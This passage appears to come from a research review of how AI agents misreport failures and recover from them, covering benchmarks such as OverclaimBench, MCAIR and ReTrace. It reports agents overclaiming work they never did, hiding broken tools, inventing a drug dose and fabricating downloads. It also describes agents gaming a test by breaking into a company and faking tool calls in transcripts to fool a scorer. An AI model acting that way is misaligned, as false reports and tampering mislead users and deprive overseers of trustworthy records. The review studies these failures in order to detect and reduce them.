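The remedy turns a loss into a gain of three points. A separate judge gave a gain of ten points, but it had five times as many training steps. It's also unclear whether the remedy prevents the collapse or delays it, because Dash and colleagues ran the stabilised versions for only 100 steps, while the fall to 55.1% took 400.

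The penalty applies only to answers that fail the checklist, and the model's own votes decide which ones fail. If the model confidently approves every item of a bad answer, the answer counts as a complete success and escapes the penalty, and its items go into the practice data labeled "met". Only the examples with known labels then counteract the error. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such examples, so even self-verification depends on some outside source of truth.

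Rewards that a model generates for itself can still work. Some trainers reward whichever answer the model gives most often, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why this can do nearly as well as rewards based on references. The paper says it is still unsettled when such training works, and proposes that it depends on whether the reward's errors share a component across a batch of examples. Scattered errors would then tend to cancel out, but a judge that leans towards approval makes the same error throughout the batch. A phone agent that reports setting an alarm it never saved already leans towards approval, so training that used its reports as the reward would start close to the collapse.

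## Training agents to report failure honestly

If a phone agent reports a 7:00 alarm that it never saved, it may have missed the permission prompt that blocked the alarm, or it may have noticed the prompt and left it out of the report. The agent needs better checks if it missed the prompt, but if it noticed, training has to change what it does with information it already has. Noticing here means only that the failure influences what the agent writes or does, not that the agent intends to deceive.

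The report itself rarely shows which explanation is right, because "your alarm is set" fits both. Other evidence can help:

- If the prompt never appeared in a screenshot, the agent can't have noticed it. If it did appear, the agent may still have overlooked it.
- The agent's written reasoning may mention the prompt before the report claims success. This is the strongest evidence that it noticed, but a lack of such a note proves little.
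- A researcher can give the agent the same record and ask it to state any problems. If it now mentions the prompt, it was able to recognise the failure, although the new instruction may also have made it read more carefully.
- A classifier may find signs of the failure in the model's internal activations. That shows the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the report.

### Files that agents never opened

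*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents claim to have done work that their own records show they didn't do. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, checking 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The files contain planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response is switched off.

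Nothing in these tasks is broken, and each task's files fit within the proprietary models' context windows. The prompts ask the agents to explain what their review covered. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs.

The labelling works as follows:

1. A program finds the lines that appear in only one file. It counts a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent, or a helper agent it had called, through a tool.
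2. If the agent opened every file, the program labels the run complete.
3. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the agent's final message and saved report alongside a list of the unopened files. It labels the run an overclaim, an omission or an admission.

| Label | What the agent told the user | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Any report, after opening every file | 366 | 32.4% |
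| Overclaim | That it had read files it never opened | 409 | 58.2% |
| Omission | Nothing about the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Admission | That it had not read everything | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either overclaimed or didn't mention the unopened files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

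In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Losing count is a poor explanation for a gap that large, though it might explain a gap of ten files. Omissions can be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but left out that it had not opened 85 of them. In an admission, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

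The program's standard is lenient because it counts a file as opened if even one line of it appears in a search result. In 17.8% of the complete runs, the agent had read less than half of the lines. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, all eight labels agreed for 91% of the runs. Most disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. Agreement doesn't prove the labels were correct, but the judge had an exact list of unopened files to compare with the report.

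Agents that overclaimed were about 1.8 times as likely to miss planted defects as agents that opened every file. The misses probably came from unread lines rather than from the false claim, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. But the false claim hid the risk from the user. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The higher miss rate was partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot.

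Some agents read a defect and still didn't notice it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof. In the reports where it approved the proof, the model often restated the flawed step in its correct form. It then claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. The model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, so rewarding candour alone wouldn't have helped.

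A further experiment shows why the number of false reports is a poor measure of honesty. Smyth and colleagues ran six models 600 times with instructions to use helper agents and 600 times with instructions not to. With helpers, the share of runs in which the agent opened every file rose from 43% to 68%, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 81% to 94%, meaning the agents were less likely to disclose the remaining gaps. The main agent may not have known which files its helpers had skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model can pass on its helpers' claims without verifying them.

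These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They designed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

### Failures in plain view

An agent working with hundreds of files may fail to report a failure because it has lost track of it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this explanation by showing the model the failure immediately before it replied. Each of the 100 tasks consisted of a user's request and tool output showing a failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. The model only had to write the reply. Six models answered under three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 replies.

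| Instructions | False success | Invented details | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The models had the same evidence under all three sets of instructions. The four fields nearly eliminated false success, so the models could evidently detect most of the failures they otherwise reported as successes.

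The rate of false success varied widely with the kind of request. For the first three models tested, it was 85% when the user demanded a choice from fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral or only urgent. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks but about 60% of these models' false successes. Most of the rest came from requests that pressed the model to conceal the failure. Choosing an option because the user has allowed no other answer is arguably a milder fault than volunteering a false claim.

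*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to discover the failure themselves while working. Its 200 tasks involve broken tools or unsuitable files, and the users never ask the agent to hide anything. The table shows how often the agents concealed the problem.

| Problem | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
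| The file reader is broken | Not reporting it | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Not reporting it | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% |

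In 45% of the tasks with a nonexistent file, the agent wrote a file itself and claimed it was the download. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it always labelled them as synthetic, which counted as honest.

The logs contain direct evidence that some agents noticed the failure. One agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. But Guo and colleagues chose ten logs as illustrations, so these cases don't show how often agents notice a failure and hide it.

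In three models with high rates of concealment, an explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess cut the rate from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. Removing the required answer format instead reduced concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points. This fits Zhu and colleagues' result for forced choices. If an agent may answer only A, B, C or D, it can't say that it couldn't open the file. An operator can reduce this problem without training by adding "could not complete" to the permitted answers.

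All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 judged every reply, including its own. The tasks were designed to fail, so the percentages don't show how often agents mislead users in ordinary work.

### Reports on ordinary coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%), and three or more in 57.

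Of 339 claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them, about 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Smaller groups misdescribed an observation (13%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12%) or credited a result to the wrong file, source or version (8%).

In many of these cases, the agent seems not to have noticed that it had failed. One agent that had to fix missing database tables added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each block began with a comment, and the agent found this out only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Both agents had done real work but hadn't checked its effect. However, an agent's later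 admission can't show what it had recognised when it wrote the report. Users may also challenge some kinds of claim more than others.

After the challenge, sorting out one of these reports took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 more minutes of agent time.

Yang and colleagues turned the patterns into FaithDetector, which prompts GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's record. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones with 2.2% false alarms. The same model caught 59.7% with 4.2% false alarms when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The judges that Advani tested for false success did much worse, but they were older models and had to judge whole attempts. FaithDetector's test also left out claims that the record couldn't settle, and the same team wrote both the detector's checklist and the test's labels.

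### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

Smyth and colleagues conjecture that the later stages of training reward a model for appearing to complete a task, without reliably checking that it did. This makes little difference on easy tasks, because the agent does the work and then reports it. A long review takes much more effort than an easy task, but claiming to have finished it takes no more.

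Training could lead an agent to overclaim in two ways. A grader that sees a convincing summary but can't check the work may score a report that claims full coverage higher than one that admits a gap, so training would penalise disclosure. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and overclaims would appear only when users set longer tasks.

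Smyth and colleagues didn't test this conjecture. In support, they cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation and add that agents may treat tool errors as minor glitches because training seldom penalizes ignoring them. But an agent that loses track of its files, or never learns what its helpers skipped, could overclaim without any such incentive. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, showing the grader only the report for one copy and the full trajectory for the other, and then compare how often they overclaim.

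Even a grader with the full trajectory needs a record that the agent can't alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried out ways to tamper with the transcripts. Smyth and colleagues recount that the evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

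### Rewarding an honest admission

After o3, OpenAI began training on tasks that couldn't be completed and rewarding the model for admitting this, according to Smyth and colleagues. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain why GPT-5 never concealed a failed download when the file didn't exist. But GPT-5 did no better than average when the download tool was missing or the file reader was broken. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

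Neither result is a controlled test of the training, because there was no copy of the model without it for comparison. The OverclaimBench tasks were also possible to complete, unlike the training tasks. Still, the results suggest that an agent that learns to admit failure on impossible tasks won't necessarily admit to cutting a long review short. Both companies still track the problem. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

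The size of the reward matters too. Suppose a completed task earns 1, an honest failure earns h, and a false claim earns 0. An agent that has a chance s of success, tries the task and reports honestly earns on average

s + (1 − s) × h

Suppose an agent earns 1 for succeeding and h for honestly reporting failure, and its attempts succeed with probability s. If it gives up at once and says so, it also earns h, so trying is worth only s × (1 − h) more than giving up. If s is 0.3, that difference is 0.24 when h is 0.2, but just 0.03 when h is 0.9. When h is that high, even a small penalty for long attempts would teach the agent to give up. Shao and colleagues' reward for mathematical proofs avoids this by keeping h at or below 0.24.

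Agents are often unsure whether they have succeeded, so a trainer can instead ask for a probability and reward calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, tasks reported with 30% confidence succeed 30% of the time. One suitable reward is

reward = y + 1 − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the true chance of success is 0.3, an agent that states 0.3 earns 1.09 on average. It earns 1.00 if it states 0 and only 0.60 if it claims to be certain. In general, the best statement is the true probability p, which earns 1 + p² on average.

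The first y in the formula rewards success. Without it, an agent could do nothing, state a confidence of 0 and get the maximum reward. With it, the average reward rises with p, so an agent can't gain by failing on purpose. These incentives don't guarantee that training will find the best strategy. A user also can't learn from a single probability which 59 files the agent skipped. To reward that kind of disclosure, the trainer has to compare the report's claims with the trajectory, as FaithDetector does.

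### Using the agent's internal state

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, leave the agent's weights unchanged and train a detector on its internal activations. They ran three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on impossible tasks adapted from Guo and colleagues and on similar solvable tasks. Of the 3,210 attempts they labelled, they called 940 unfaithful because the agent claimed or implied success on an impossible task. The other 2,270 were faithful, with 1,431 real successes and 839 honest failures.

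At each step, the activations in one layer of the model, taken at the end of its input, form a vector. The detector joins three such vectors into one:

z = [first step; weighted average of the last few steps; final report]

The average covers two or three steps and gives more weight to later ones. With three steps, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A logistic regression then turns z into a risk score:

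risk = σ(w·z + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that unfaithful attempts get scores near 1 and faithful ones get scores near 0. To monitor a running attempt, the detector uses the current step in place of the final report.

The detector's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 on the three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge. The detector's F1 score was about 0.79. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, but if precision and recall were equal, the detector would wrongly flag about 9% of faithful attempts.

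Part of the AUROC may come from recognising impossible tasks rather than dishonest reports. A detector that flagged every impossible task and no solvable one would score about 0.82, because most of the faithful attempts were successes on solvable tasks. The real detector scores higher. Even if it separated false reports from successes perfectly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.79 for telling false reports from honest failures to reach its overall score.

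The kind of task does seem to influence the detector, however. The first vector comes from before the agent has used any tool, so it can't contain evidence of a failure. Yet removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. The detector may therefore do worse on unfamiliar tasks, although Xu and colleagues report that a few labelled examples help it adapt.

When the risk exceeds 0.5, MCAIR prompts the agent to check whether its evidence supports its progress. A similar check can replace an unsupported claim in the final report with an admission before the report reaches the user. The table shows the share of attempts that ended in an unfaithful report.

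| Instructions to the agent | Gemma 3 12B | With MCAIR | Qwen3-8B | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Report limitations truthfully | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average reduction is 40.6 percentage points. The agent gets prompts to review its history but no description of what went wrong, which again suggests that agents often have the evidence they need. But the main comparison doesn't include agents that got the same prompts on every attempt, so it's unclear how much the detector contributes.

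The effect on task success is also unclear. Qwen3-8B misreported 80.9% of its attempts without correction, so only a small share of these trials can have involved solvable tasks. A false alarm might also make an agent withdraw a correct report.

### Reporting failure too readily

In a test where every tool is broken, an agent that always reports failure gets a perfect score for honesty. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark has this weakness. They acknowledge that they need matching tasks with working tools to test whether their stricter instructions make agents less likely to report success when they have succeeded.

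Training on impossible tasks carries the same risk. If the trainer uses only impossible tasks, say 100 of them, and rewards admissions of failure, the agent can earn the full reward by always reporting failure, without reading any tool results. Adding 100 solvable tasks, which earn the reward only if the agent completes them and reports the result correctly, halves the average reward for always reporting failure. The solvable tasks should look like the impossible ones at the start, or the agent can learn to recognise impossible tasks by their wording. For the alarm task, the trainer could use the same request on two phones, one that has already granted the permission and one that refuses it. The agent would then have to look at the screen to know what to report.

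The trainer can use the same pairs to test the trained agent, measuring how often it reports failure on the impossible tasks, how many of the solvable tasks it completes, and how often it reports a completed task as failed. Reporting failure more often on the impossible tasks is an improvement only if the other two measures don't get much worse.

Some recent models already understate their progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had customer-service agents end every message with a tag naming the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the true state of the environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in 87% to 89% of cases after the task was complete, but in only 6% to 12% mid-task, when they mostly named a stage that had already passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right in 74% to 100% of cases mid-task, but in only 48% to 64% after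 the task was complete, when all their wrong tags named an earlier stage.

Something other than honesty training may have caused these errors. Some of the tasks ended with a transfer to a human, which an agent could reasonably regard as unresolved, and the models also tended to withhold the "completed" tag until the customer indicated the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues don't attribute the errors to caution. Whatever the cause, a system that relies on these tags to decide when to stop would keep an agent working on a finished task, giving it more chances to break something that already works.

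## Recovering after a failure has been noticed

An agent that has noticed a failure can retry, undo its work, restart, continue from the wrong state, or stop and ask for help. Each option has requirements that the situation may not meet.

| Option | Example from the alarm task | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Tap Save again after the app has frozen | A fault that may clear, and an action that does no harm if done twice |
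| Undo | Delete a 7:00 p.m. alarm and return to the time picker | A way to reverse every unwanted effect |
| Restart | Reset the phone to its state before the task | A saved copy of that state |
| Continue | Edit the 7:00 p.m. alarm so that it rings in the morning | A goal that is still within reach |
| Stop and ask | Tell the user that the app lacks permission | Somebody who can answer |

Retrying suits faults in the environment but rarely fixes errors caused by the agent's own policy, because tapping the same wrong button usually has the same result. Continuing needs no special support, but it can leave side effects. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finishes organising a folder but has silently overwritten files the user wanted to keep.

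Researchers can easily restart a task in a benchmark by resetting the whole computer, but the operators of a live website won't reset it for one agent. In a browser, software can often undo a step by going back a page. But 87% of the tasks in OSWorld and 79% of those in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark, are not web tasks. In those tasks, the agent usually has to work out for itself how to get back to an earlier state through the interface.

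### Actions that can't be undone

Even a full reset of the agent's device doesn't reverse everything the agent has changed. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) models rolling an agent back to a saved checkpoint, and notes that this doesn't directly restore mailboxes, payment systems or remote databases. If a phone agent texts the wrong person, resetting the phone won't unsend the message. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before it sent the message may also have no record of sending it, and could send it again.

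In such cases the agent can only compensate, for example with a refund or a correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes a planning method that borrows this idea from databases and reverses a workflow through compensating actions. Users may prefer some ways of compensating to others. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to choose between pairs of recovery plans, and used a reward model to rank the plans.

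Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, puts them at about 0.8% of agents' actions. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

Detecting a failure afterwards is too late for actions that can't be undone, so the agent has to stop and ask beforehand, which agents don't reliably do. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Do It!?* that computer-use agents tend to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or infeasible, and act on assumptions when a request is ambiguous. OpenAI tests for related problems. Its GPT-5.5 system card measures whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidentally destroying data, and its GPT-5.6 card also covers user confirmations.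 According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

### Going back or starting again

An agent that can return to an earlier step has to decide how far back to go. Bang and colleagues compared starting points for retries on 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open computer-use agent, had failed. Another model marked the step where each attempt first went wrong. The agent then got five new tries from each of four starting points: the beginning of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, and a step that a model had picked.

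Every starting point partway through the task led to more successes than restarting did. The advantage was largest when the agent had only a few tries and shrank with more tries. Because even going back to a random earlier step worked better than restarting, an agent doesn't have to locate its mistake exactly to benefit from going back.

These results show how much an ideal method of returning to an earlier state would help. The researchers reached each starting point by resetting the computer and replaying the recorded actions, which an agent in real use generally can't do.

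### Testing whether an agent got back

There has been little evidence of how well agents recover by themselves. *Always-On Agents* counted 27 works on rollback among 435, and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds, how much work it loses or what it costs. Bang and colleagues built an evaluation called ReTrace to measure the success rate.

As with action-level checks, screenshots can miss hidden changes, so comparing the screens before the error and after recovery isn't enough to show that the agent has undone its error. For example, the phone agent might open the settings by mistake, revoke the clock app's permission to set alarms, and then return to the time picker. The picker looks the same as before, but tapping Save now opens a permission prompt.

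ReTrace therefore tests what happens next. Bang and colleagues call a recovery transition-consistent if the same later actions have the same results as they would have had from the original state. In the example, the tap on Save fails this test. Checking every hidden detail after each action would be impractical, so ReTrace replays all the remaining actions and checks the outcome of the task:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and the system keeps the successful attempts.
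2. It replays each attempt three times and discards those that don't succeed every time, since a replay proves nothing if the same actions can give different results. About 64% remain.
3. It picks a screen partway through an attempt as the target. A copy of the same model, instructed to go off course, then takes usually one wrong step, or up to five in a harder version.
4. The agent under test takes over and has a limited number of steps.
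5. From wherever the agent ends up, the system replays the rest of the original attempt. The recovery counts only if the task succeeds and the recovered screen is almost identical to the target.

The screenshot comparison in step 5 is still useful because the replay can succeed despite a visible difference, such as an extra window that the later clicks miss. When the two checks disagreed, human reviewers agreed with the screenshot comparison 61% of the time and with the replay 39%. The combined test reports a failure whenever the two checks disagree, so the reviewers' 81% agreement with it means only that they considered 81% of these recoveries failures. The reviewers were also instructed to prioritize what they could see, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how well ReTrace detects hidden changes.

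The replay can also miss hidden changes that don't affect the outcome the benchmark's program checks. An agent that overwrote the user's files while off course could pass if the task didn't involve those files.

### How often agents get back

Bang and colleagues first let each agent continue with its usual instructions, without telling it that anything had gone wrong. The table shows how often each agent restored the target state on OSWorld when allowed up to 2, 5 or 10 steps.

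| Agent | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The rates are low, and the three agents that do best with two steps do worse as they get more. Bang and colleagues conclude that more steps don't overcome the agents' limitations. The design of the test could also explain the result. An agent with its usual instructions has no reason to stop at the target screen. If it closes the wrong window and then carries on with the task, it has recovered sensibly, but the screen no longer matches the target. The table therefore shows that agents rarely stop at an earlier state, but it is weaker evidence of how often they recover.

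The researchers then gave each model explicit instructions to recover, with a screenshot of the state it had to restore. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tests. The models evidently had some ability to recover that they didn't use unprompted, but even the best often failed.

The general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, improved much more than the two agents with specialised training. In a further test on OSWorld, which varied the settings and gave agents one wrong step to reverse, EvoCUA-32B succeeded in at most 4.4% of cases and UI-TARS in 27% to 32%. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on attempts that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. They didn't compare the same model before and after such training, but Wu and colleagues did, and their model got worse at choosing the action that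 would reverse a step.

### Why better detection may not raise task success

In the explicit test, the agent was told in its instructions that it was in an error state and shown where to return, but it often couldn't get there, so better detection would not have helped. The same gap between detecting errors and recovering from them appeared in GUI-RobustEval, where help with clicking more than doubled GPT 5.1's success after errors but barely changed how many errors it noticed.

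Bang and colleagues also tested recovery during whole tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus checked for an error after every step. When it found one, it chose an earlier step to return to, and the agent had up to ten extra steps to get there. The agent then resumed the task without the mistaken steps in its history. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed, averaged over two runs.

| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
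|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

All four agents had the same error detector, but only the two that were better at recovering did better with it. The differences are small, and some results varied by about four points between runs, so the pattern across agents is more suggestive than any single result. EvoCUA-32B did worse when it was allowed more recoveries per task, while Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS did better.

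A separate test with three runs gives somewhat firmer evidence for Qwen3.5-9B. The model's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when its recovery instructions included the history only up to the target step. Including the mistaken steps cut the gain to about one percentage point. But no comparison group got the extra steps or the shortened history without trying to go back, so part of the gain may come from the extra steps or the shortened history.

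A poor recovery can do harm because the agent then acts as if the recovery had worked. In one task, the agent had to select text on a slide and right-align it. The failed recovery left the mouse pointer over the alignment button, so the agent clicked the button without selecting the text. In another task, a terminal window covered the font menu after the recovery, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open. Checking the recovery could catch such cases, just as an action-level check catches failures in ordinary steps.

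### Training on injected tool faults

Recovery is simpler when a tool returns an explicit error, because the error often indicates what to do. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on such faults. Their catalogue of errors includes these:

| Fault | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Malformed request | Check the documentation, correct the request and send it again |
| Missing permission | Stop and report it |
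| Resource not found | Check the address, then try another tool |
| Internal server error | Retry with growing pauses, and stop after three or four attempts |
| Time-out | Retry with growing pauses |
| Too many requests | Wait as long as the server asks |

The rule for time-outs is risky for payments, because the server may have completed the request before the connection failed.

To create training data, Vuddanti and colleagues injected faults into recorded tool-use tasks and cut each attempt off at its first error. GPT-5, guided by the catalogue, then wrote the rest, which could include retries, corrected requests, a change of tool or an honest stop. About 80% of the more than 50,000 resulting trajectories contain a recovery, and the rest are clean successes that help the agent keep its ordinary skills. The recovery steps get extra weight in fine-tuning:

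loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the recovery steps

Here λ sets the extra weight. According to Vuddanti and colleagues, agents trained on the faults without the written recoveries tended to retry once and didn't learn to change their plan or switch tools.

When the trained agent encounters an error during use, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 example faults and carries out the recovery stored with it. The next table shows results on tasks with injected faults. ToolBench is the same model trained only on successful attempts, ToolReflect learned from pairs of bad and corrected tool calls, and CRITIC has a second model review each call.

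| Agent | Gemma 3 12B: faults recovered | Gemma 3 12B: tasks completed | Llama 3.1 8B: faults recovered | Llama 3.1 8B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.8% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| ToolBench | 32.8% | 57.4% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| ToolReflect | 65.9% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| CRITIC | 76.3% | 72.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| PALADIN | 89.7% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| PALADIN without the lookup | 61.4% | 57.3% | 48.6% | 42.7% |

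The full system did best and also misreported fewer failures. With Gemma, the share of failures reported as successes fell from 71% without extra training to 17% with the full system. The system took only about one more step per task.

The last row shows that without the lookup, the PALADIN agents completed no more tasks than agents trained only on successes. Two larger models still completed more tasks than their ToolBench versions, by 6 and 14 points, but they also lost much of their advantage. The stored recoveries therefore account for a large part of the result, at least with the smaller models.

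Recovering from a fault also didn't guarantee success, since an agent can get past a broken tool and still misunderstand the request. With the model AM-Thinking, CRITIC recovered from 90% of faults but completed only 62% of tasks, while ToolReflect recovered from 87% and completed 73%.

Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN recovered from more than 79% of faults missing from its catalogue. But almost all the figures they give for this test are identical to those from the main test, so they are weak evidence about unseen faults. They also report that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it hadn't seen. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery for each fault. A system that looks up its answers in a similar catalogue may do well on such a test without being as reliable on real tools.

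### Training on corrective robot movements

Robots seldom get an error message, and advice in words may not help them much, because an instruction like "move left" doesn't specify how far to move. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to supply the corrective movement instead.

They used a simulator in which a motion planner completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses, which can be written A → B → C → D. The method creates each training example as follows:

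1. It shifts or rotates one pose, so that the arm goes to B′ instead of B, or freezes the arm for a while. It keeps the attempt if the task then fails.
2. It picks a point P on the faulty path and a point Q on the correct one. The difference between them, in position, rotation and grip, is a candidate recovery action.
3. It replays the task as A → P → Q → B → C → D, and keeps the recovery action only if the task now succeeds.

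Step 3, like ReTrace's test, evaluates a recovery by whether the rest of the task works afterwards. It also removes corrections that look right but would, for example, knock the gripper into the object.

The final dataset had 131,000 pairs of failures and recovery actions, and about 56,000 examples without a failure, from three tasks in which the arm picks up, pushes or stacks cubes. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on this dataset. Every ten steps, the model checks the camera images and takes over from the robot's policy if it predicts a failure. It makes one corrective movement and hands control back. Each row of the table shows average success over three tasks.

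| Policy and test | Without FailSafe | With FailSafe |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, familiar tasks | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA, familiar tasks | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, familiar tasks | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, new objects | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a different robot arm | 85.3% | 92.0% |

The familiar tasks had new arrangements of objects and a camera view that FailSafe hadn't seen. Each of those averages comes from 75 runs, so OpenVLA succeeded in 17 more runs and π0-FAST in only three more. The whole gain on the different arm came from stacking cubes, where success rose from 56% to 76%.

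On 1,712 held-out examples, FailSafe correctly judged whether there was a failure in 91% of cases, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. About 76% of the examples were failures, so always reporting a failure would have been more accurate than GPT-4o. FailSafe also named the right type of failure 84% of the time. These examples contained the same kinds of shift, rotation and freeze as the training data. The corrections can work with new objects and a different arm, but Lin and colleagues didn't test separately on new kinds of fault.

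FailSafe also did not compare its corrections with random movements. In one example, the arm was almost motionless until FailSafe nudged it, and many other nudges might have freed it too. All the tests took place in simulation. The method corrects only movements, so it has no recovery action if the robot has picked up the wrong cube.

A similar filter could produce training data for computer-use agents by keeping only recoveries after which the remaining actions complete the task. Bang and colleagues suggest training on wrong states, target states and the actions that connect them, but haven't yet tried it.

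## Whether failure detection beats a higher success rate

Developers with a fixed training budget can use it to make an agent fail less often or to help the agent detect more of its failures. The value of detecting a failure depends on what the agent does next, so a fair comparison has to include the retry or report that follows.

### What one retry is worth

Suppose an agent attempts a task, checks the result, tries again if the check flags a failure, and submits the second result without checking it. Five rates determine how much this helps:

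- p is the success rate of first attempts.
- d is the detection rate.
- f is the false alarm rate.
- q is the chance that a retry fixes a detected failure.
- r is the chance that a retry preserves a success that the check wrongly flagged.

The success rate changes by

(1 − p)dq − pf(1 − r)

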